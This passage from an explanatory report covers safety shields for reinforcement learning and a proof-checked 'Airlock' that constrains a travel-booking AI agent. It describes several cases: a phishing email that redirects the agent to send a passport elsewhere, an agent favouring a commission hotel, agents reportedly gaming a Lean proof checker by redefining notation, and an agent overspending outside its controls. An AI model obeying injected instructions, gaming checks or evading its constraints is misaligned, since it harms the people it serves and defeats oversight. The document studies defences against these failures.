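The rewards are negative because they measure the costs of pumping and flooding. Repairing the shield lowered the reward by about 2 per cent compared with the fixed shield, while the fixed program had a much lower reward. Two methods that train a network to respect safety limits without blocking its actions succeeded in training, but after the change they succeeded in only about 1 per cent of cases.

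These success rates measure compliance with the repaired rules, which is fair to the engineers because no controller could have satisfied the original rules. But someone who had relied on a promise to pump whenever the water was high would have less protection than before.

The second test used the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. Partway through a dive, oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the shield assumed. The fixed shield failed in every run, while the self-repairing shield always kept the submarine supplied. With the self-repairing shield, the average reward was 59, compared with 225 in training, partly because the game had become harder. In the repair log that Georgescu and colleagues print, the system kept the oxygen rule by deleting two goals for rescuing divers.

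A repair like this could break a commitment. In the lender's case, the promised minimum balance is 20 and the delivery fee rises from 10 to 15. If the shield detects the rise while no fee is due, it can require a balance of 75 for a purchase, so that the balance stays at 20 or more. If it detects the rise only after a purchase, it may be too late to keep the balance at 20, and the repair procedure would weaken the promise. The lender should let the layer repair its assumptions by itself but not change the promise without the lender's consent.

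A shield can also account for uncertainty from the start. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for the probability of each outcome, and the shield uses the worst values in that range. For example, suppose the lender accepts an 8 per cent chance that a purchase costs more than 30, and 5 of the last 100 purchases did. A shield that uses the plain estimate of 5 per cent permits the purchase. The 95 per cent range runs from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent, so a robust shield blocks the purchase. If 50 of 1,000 purchases had cost more than 30, the top of the range would be about 6.5 per cent, and the robust shield would permit the purchase too.

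The comparison of the two kinds of shield covered six simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and an overall confidence of 95 per cent. In Pacman, for instance, the agent had to avoid a ghost with a probability of at least 0.95. With a small or moderate number of samples, agents using shields based on plain estimates earned high rewards but often missed the required safety level. Agents using robust shields met it but earned less until there was more data. With too little data, the robust shields sometimes couldn't be built.

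The tests alone are weak evidence of safety, since each measurement used only 15 episodes and three random seeds. An agent with a 5 per cent failure rate would complete 15 episodes without failing 46 per cent of the time. The proof is stronger evidence, but it requires the samples to come from the environment where the agent will work. It also can't rule out an event that has never appeared in the data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know which events are possible or that every possible event has at least a certain probability. A new kind of fee could violate both assumptions.

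Changing a shield can also disrupt the policy it constrains. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield updates its model as the agent gathers experience. Rewards dropped after the first update, at 1,000 episodes, because the new shield permitted different actions, then recovered as the policy adapted. An agent that makes only a few large deals might not have time to adapt.

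### Pedestrians and cars that must yield

Sometimes people learn to take advantage of a rule even though the rule and the physical environment stay the same. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study how pedestrians and self-driving cars interact at crossings. Crossing in front of an ordinary car is a game of Chicken, because the driver might be distracted or drunk. According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, his model suggests that pedestrians could step out "with impunity" in front of automated cars, which are cautious by design. This could make the cars so slow in cities that fewer people would want them.

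The rule to yield has the opposite effect from a price floor, because the car can no longer hold its course. The car's makers adopted the rule to prevent injuries, but pedestrians can rely on it as much as they could on a promise.

They have to know which cars follow the rule, though. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that automated cars will arrive gradually, so people may wait because they can't tell who or what is driving. To see how much this matters, suppose crossing at once is worth 1 to a pedestrian, being hit costs 1,000, and one human driver in a hundred fails to stop. If a share a of cars are automated and always stop, stepping out in front of an unidentified car pays only if

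10(1 − a) < 1, which means a > 0.9.

However, if automated cars are easy to recognise, pedestrians can benefit from stepping out in front of them from the first day. A visible roof sensor could therefore delay passengers a lot, even though it makes the car no less safe.

Millard-Ball's result is a model's prediction, and many people may keep waiting at the kerb out of habit, courtesy or fear that the car will malfunction. A good test would measure whether people step out more often in front of recognisable automated cars than ordinary ones, and whether the difference grows with experience. Trials with pedestrians who have never encountered an automated car would probably underestimate the problem.

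Pedestrians also gain the time that passengers lose to these delays, and Millard-Ball thinks the cars could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking. A city that wanted to protect passengers' time would do better to add and enforce traffic signals than to let cars sometimes refuse to stop.

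## How do the parts fit together in one complete design?

A family hires a travel agency to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agency will use an AI agent that the family can't inspect. The family wants limits on what the agent spends and where it sends a passport, and the agency wants to be sure it gets paid.

Ciliberto and colleagues use this trip to explain Proof-Carrying Contracts, a design that combines custody, isolation, attestation and a clock in one constraint layer, the Airlock. With each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call respects the contract. The Airlock performs the call only after verifying the proof. The idea comes from Necula's proof-carrying code of 1997, in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety, which the recipient checks before running the program.

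### The travel contract

The family and the agency sign these terms:

- The agent never commits more than 2,000 euros to the trip, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The Airlock holds a separate 300 euros, which the agency receives once all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa.
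- If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 back.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties also appoint an "expert" when they sign. The expert is a particular AI model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from their photos and reviews. Its first rating of a hotel stands unless the evidence changes.

In the paper's example session, the agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because Belvedere pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the call, since the record contains no qualifying rating for Belvedere. The agent asks the expert to rate Belvedere and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5. It moves on to Hotel Aurora, which the expert rates 8, and the Airlock accepts a booking there for one night at 900 euros.

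Next the agent reads an email, apparently from the visa office, that asks it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to do so, but the Airlock rejects the call because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock doesn't have to detect that the email is an attack. The agent then tries to collect the fee while the visa is still pending, and this fails too. After sending the passport to the consulate, booking the other nights and obtaining the visa, the agent requests payment again. This time the Airlock releases the 300 euros without needing the family's approval, so the family can't withhold a fee that the agency has earned.

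### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock keeps a record of the bookings, the money committed, the ratings, the recipients of the passport and the status of the visa. Call the contents of this record a state, s, and write C(s) if s satisfies the contract. The agent may see only part of the state, which is its view, v. Each tool comes with a model, D, which describes what using it can lead to. D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting from state s, may produce state s′ at some point before it finishes. For a call with input i, the agent has to prove that, for every s and s′,

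if View(s) = v and C(s) and D(i, s, s′), then C(s′).

For each starting state it can't rule out, the agent must prove that every resulting state the tool's model allows satisfies the contract. It must also prove that the model allows at least one result from each of those starting states. Otherwise, a call that the model didn't cover would pass automatically, because a claim about all of its results is trivially true when there are none.

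A simple model of the booking tool allows two results for the night at Aurora. Either nothing changes, or the record gains a booking with 900 euros committed. Both satisfy the contract, so the proof is short. For Belvedere, the second result would include a hotel without a rating of 7, so the statement that both results satisfy the contract is false and has no valid proof.

Hiding information from the agent makes its task harder. Suppose it could see only that commitments so far were between 900 and 1,000 euros. It would have to prove each booking safe on the assumption that 1,000 was already committed, so it could commit at most another 1,000 even if the true total was 900.

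### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, regardless of who found it or why they wanted it.

Formal proofs divide the work in the same way. Finding a proof may take a long search, but the proof lists its steps, and a small program can check that each step follows from fixed rules. If the agent submits a bad proof, the checker rejects it and the agent loses the time it spent. The family therefore has to trust the checker, but not the agent or the software it used to find the proof.

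The design uses Lean, a programming language in which people also write proofs. Lean's kernel checks these proofs. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs. If the Airlock accepts a proof only when several kernels all accept it, one sound kernel among them is enough to keep out invalid proofs.

The Airlock has to specify the statement to be proved, because an agent that could choose it would choose an easy one. An agent could also make the required statement trivially true by redefining its notation. Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents have already exploited a Lean submission system in this way.

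There is no general procedure for finding these proofs, so an agent may fail to justify a safe call. The family might then get no trip, but the agent wouldn't have broken the contract.

### Keeping the contract between calls

Prices and bookings can change while the agent is working on a proof, so the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step that reads the current state, then waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. For the trip, it closes the contract when waiting longer might leave too little time to finish by day 30.

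Each request includes the number of control steps its proof allows for, and the proof must cover every state reachable within those steps. After that, the Airlock rejects the proof. This deals with approvals that are out of date by the time an action takes place, though longer-lasting proofs are usually harder to find.

The control step must also be able to keep satisfying the contract from any state that satisfies it. For the lender's minimum balance, a clause that says only "the balance is at least 20" isn't enough, because a fee that is already due could still take the balance below 20 even if the contract is closed. The contract's author has to write in the whole safe set that a shield would compute.

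Ciliberto and colleagues present it as an advantage that the parties only have to state what must stay true, without designing a policy for which calls to permit. In the lender's case, some of that design work is still needed to find a strong enough clause. Whoever writes the clause is at least less likely to overlook the problem, because the Airlock won't start a contract without a valid proof that the control step can keep it.

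### The theorem and its seven assumptions

The main theorem holds for every agent, including a malicious one, and for any sequence of requests. It guarantees that the protection the parties specified holds in the world at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes. The agency gets its fee only if the trip was fully arranged when the payment began. The Airlock terminates the contract only when a control step has found one of the agreed reasons. If there is a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

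The word "begins" matters because the theorem doesn't guarantee that a bank completes the transfer or that the agent arranges the trip. Leaving the deadline aside, these are promises that something will happen, and a mechanism that only checks each step can't enforce them.

The proof goes one operation at a time. The contract starts in a state that satisfies its clauses. Each accepted call preserves them, and so does each control step, so they always hold in the record. Two of the assumptions, fidelity and adequacy, then extend this result from the record to the world. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest how the parties might divide responsibility for the assumptions. For the trip, the division could look like this:

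| Assumption | In ordinary words | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker's developers, and people who build independent checkers |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes everything that can happen while the tool runs | The tool's author, with evidence from the service behind it |
| Initialisation and control | The contract starts in a compliant state, and the control step can keep it compliant | The contract's author, with a proof that the Airlock checks first |
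| Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its published procedure and runs exactly the call that the proof was about | The Airlock's developer for the code, and an attestation for the running copy |
| Fidelity | The record remains a true description of the world | The payment provider, the booking service, the hotels and the authors of the recording software |
| Adequacy | Whenever a true record satisfies the contract, the family has the protection it wanted | The family and the agency |
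| Isolation | The agent can change the world or the record only through calls that the Airlock approves | Whoever provides the Airlock |

None of the seven concerns the agent's aims or competence, so one assessment of the checker, the Airlock and the tools covers every agent that uses them. Payment and booking tools can come as ready-made modules, each with its own proofs, for use in many contracts. Anyone who combines modules has to check that they don't interfere with each other.

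The theorem's assumptions largely match what a buyer facing the price floor needs to check. Execution integrity corresponds to the buyer's check of identity, and fidelity and adequacy correspond to its check of meaning. The buyer's check of coverage corresponds mostly to isolation, since "coverage" in the theorem refers to the tools' models. No assumption corresponds to the buyer's check of permanence. The theorem applies only to a contract that stays the same from start to close, so it gives a buyer no assurance if the seller can have the contract replaced.

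### A false record

The budget shows how much fidelity depends on outside companies. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction, it records the instruction's spending limit as money already committed. It keeps that entry even if the request times out, because the charge may still arrive later. The family's protection is then a chain:

amount charged ≤ limits issued ≤ amounts recorded ≤ 2,000

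The agent's proofs establish only the last inequality. The second depends on the Airlock's payment software and on nobody else having the credentials to issue payments. The first depends on the payment provider. If the provider lets merchants exceed a limit by 5 per cent, the family can pay 2,100 euros while the record shows 2,000 and every proof is valid. Recording each limit with the tolerance included fixes this if the author of the payment software knows about the tolerance.

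Bookings are harder to protect. The Airlock can check that a confirmation really came from the booking service, but the hotel may still give the room to someone else. The agency would then collect its 300 euros even though the family had no room. Which assumption has failed depends on what the record was supposed to mean. If "booked" means that the hotel is holding the room, the record is false and fidelity has failed. If it means only that the service once sent a confirmation, the record is true but not enough to protect the family, so adequacy has failed.

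### A missing clause

The travel contract seems to lack a clause requiring bookings that the family can cancel. In the session, the agent books hotels before it has the visa. If the consulate then refuses the visa, the Airlock refunds the 300 euros and closes the contract as agreed, but the family may have to pay up to 2,000 euros for rooms it can't use.

The contract also does not prevent the agency from favouring its partners. It stops the agent from booking Belvedere, which is rated 5, but it would allow a partner hotel rated 7 even if a cheaper hotel nearby were rated 9.

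Ciliberto and colleagues give another example, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. They suggest using AI "formalizers" to draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy the contract but nobody would want. A formalizer might well have found the visa problem. But it can't prove that it has found every such problem, because only the parties know what they wanted.

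The expert also leaves a gap in the guarantee because it is a learned judge. The theorem guarantees only that each booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, and a hotel could write its description to get such a rating.

### Another route

Suppose the agent also has a login for the family's payment account and spends 500 euros outside the Airlock, taking the total over the budget. If the record doesn't change, it is now false, so fidelity fails. If the record changes to show the overspending, the contract is already broken. In that case, the tools' models either left this possibility out or should have prevented the contract from starting.

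The agent can do useful work only if it loses the login. An engineer could instead try to repair the theorem by adding to the models everything the agent might do with the login. But if the agent can overspend at any time, no call is provably safe, and the Airlock will reject them all.

Isolation doesn't restrain the agency's staff, so the Airlock also needs to hold the family's payment credentials. Information can also leak through the agent's neural network if it runs on an outside company's servers, because that company receives everything the agent reads. The Airlock keeps the passport's contents hidden, but the company may see the family's other messages.

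### Compared with a rule engine or a smart contract

A rule engine decides by itself whether to permit each call. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a commercial example, which Amazon offers in preview. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents, and people approve them. Automated reasoning checks for conflicts between rules and for ways to reach resources that the company hasn't approved. The engine enforces the rules outside the agent's software, where the agent can't change them. Because the company can still change the rules, they give a counterparty little protection.

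*LEANGUARD* (2026) is closer to the Airlock. It also uses Lean, but a decision procedure that has been proved correct checks each call, so the agent doesn't have to prove anything. After a refusal, the system can search for a similar call that the rules allow, and supply the proof itself.

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that fixed rules block too much. For example, a limit of 600 euros per night keeps a three-night trip within a 2,000-euro budget, but it blocks a trip that costs 900 euros for the first night and 500 for each of the others, even though the total of 1,900 is within the budget. They prove that a rule engine that never approves an unsafe call can approve only calls that a proof could justify. When no algorithm can decide which calls are safe, any such engine must block some safe ones.

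This is a real advantage in general, but a rule engine that kept a running total would permit the 1,900-euro trip too. Checking all three limits in the travel contract takes only a sum, a comparison and a short list of recipients, so a rule engine with custody of the money and the passport could probably enforce the contract just as well. Proofs are more useful where the safety of a call depends on a long argument about hidden information or later events. The list of assumptions is useful either way, because a rule engine also depends on true records, a complete contract and an isolated agent.

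A smart contract can hold the 300 euros and release them under a public rule, and the family wouldn't need an attestation to check which rule was running. But a blockchain can't keep a passport secret or book a room by itself. The Airlock can do both because it holds the document and the credentials, but the family has to trust the hardware and software that run it. The two can work together, with the Airlock making payments over a blockchain. Neither can verify by itself whether the consulate has granted a visa.

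### Preventing a breach or paying for one

The alternative to this design is to let the agent act and make someone pay if it breaks the contract. The verifiable insurance described by Hua and colleagues works this way. *Agent Contracts* (2026) partly does too. It describes a framework for limiting an agent's resources, in which a violation triggers automatic termination. Stopping later calls doesn't undo the call that broke the limit. If the agent has spent 1,900 of its 2,000 euros and the next purchase costs 300, termination comes after the family has spent 2,200.

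Compensation, like the seller's deposit, deters a breach only if it exceeds the gain. Losing the 300-euro fee wouldn't stop the agency from booking Belvedere for a 400-euro commission, whereas the Airlock rejects the booking however large the commission is.

Money can't repair some losses. If the agent sends the passport to a thief, no payment will make its contents secret again. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions in advance, makes a similar case for prevention, since an agent can correct the call and try again after a mistaken refusal, but a mistaken action may be irreversible. A refusal can also do harm, for instance if someone else takes the last room before the agent tries again.

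Compensation can still help when an assumption behind the theorem turns out to be false. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a contract could compare the payment provider's statements with the recorded instructions and refund any excess from money set aside. They warn that an automatic refund would need the same analysis as any other tool, since it too can act on a false record. Compensation also needs somebody who has agreed to pay. The hotel that gives away the family's room hasn't signed the travel contract, so the family and the agency have to decide beforehand which of them bears that loss.

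For this trip, it makes sense to prevent the breaches that the Airlock can control, such as a leaked passport, and to insure against the ones it can't, such as a cancelled room. But prevention also creates a risk for outsiders, because the same mechanism could make a threat or a price-fixing agreement more dependable. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might need extra approval or disclosure before an Airlock will run them.

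### What exists so far

Ciliberto and colleagues have published definitions and proofs in Lean, together with their code. A computer can therefore check that the formal conclusions follow from the stated assumptions, but not that a hotel keeps its reservations or that the Lean definitions mean what readers of the paper take them to mean. Anthropic gave a similar warning about FlashProve, its system for proving which language model produced a reply. The developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

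The paper reports no measured evaluation, and the session with the two hotels is an illustration with only sketched proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues propose measuring whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs before their requests expire, and how much overhead the whole system adds compared with other safeguards. They would count completed tasks as well as violations, so that a system couldn't score well by rejecting everything. Lean's existing automation can handle simple arithmetic and short lists, so a trip like this one may well be practical. It is unknown how often agents would find harder proofs in time, and the design has the most to offer over a rule engine in cases that need those proofs.

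The construction also covers only one agent under one contract, so the guarantee doesn't carry over if the agency's agent hands the visa application to a specialist's agent. Ciliberto and colleagues leave subcontracts and multiple agents sharing resources to a second paper.
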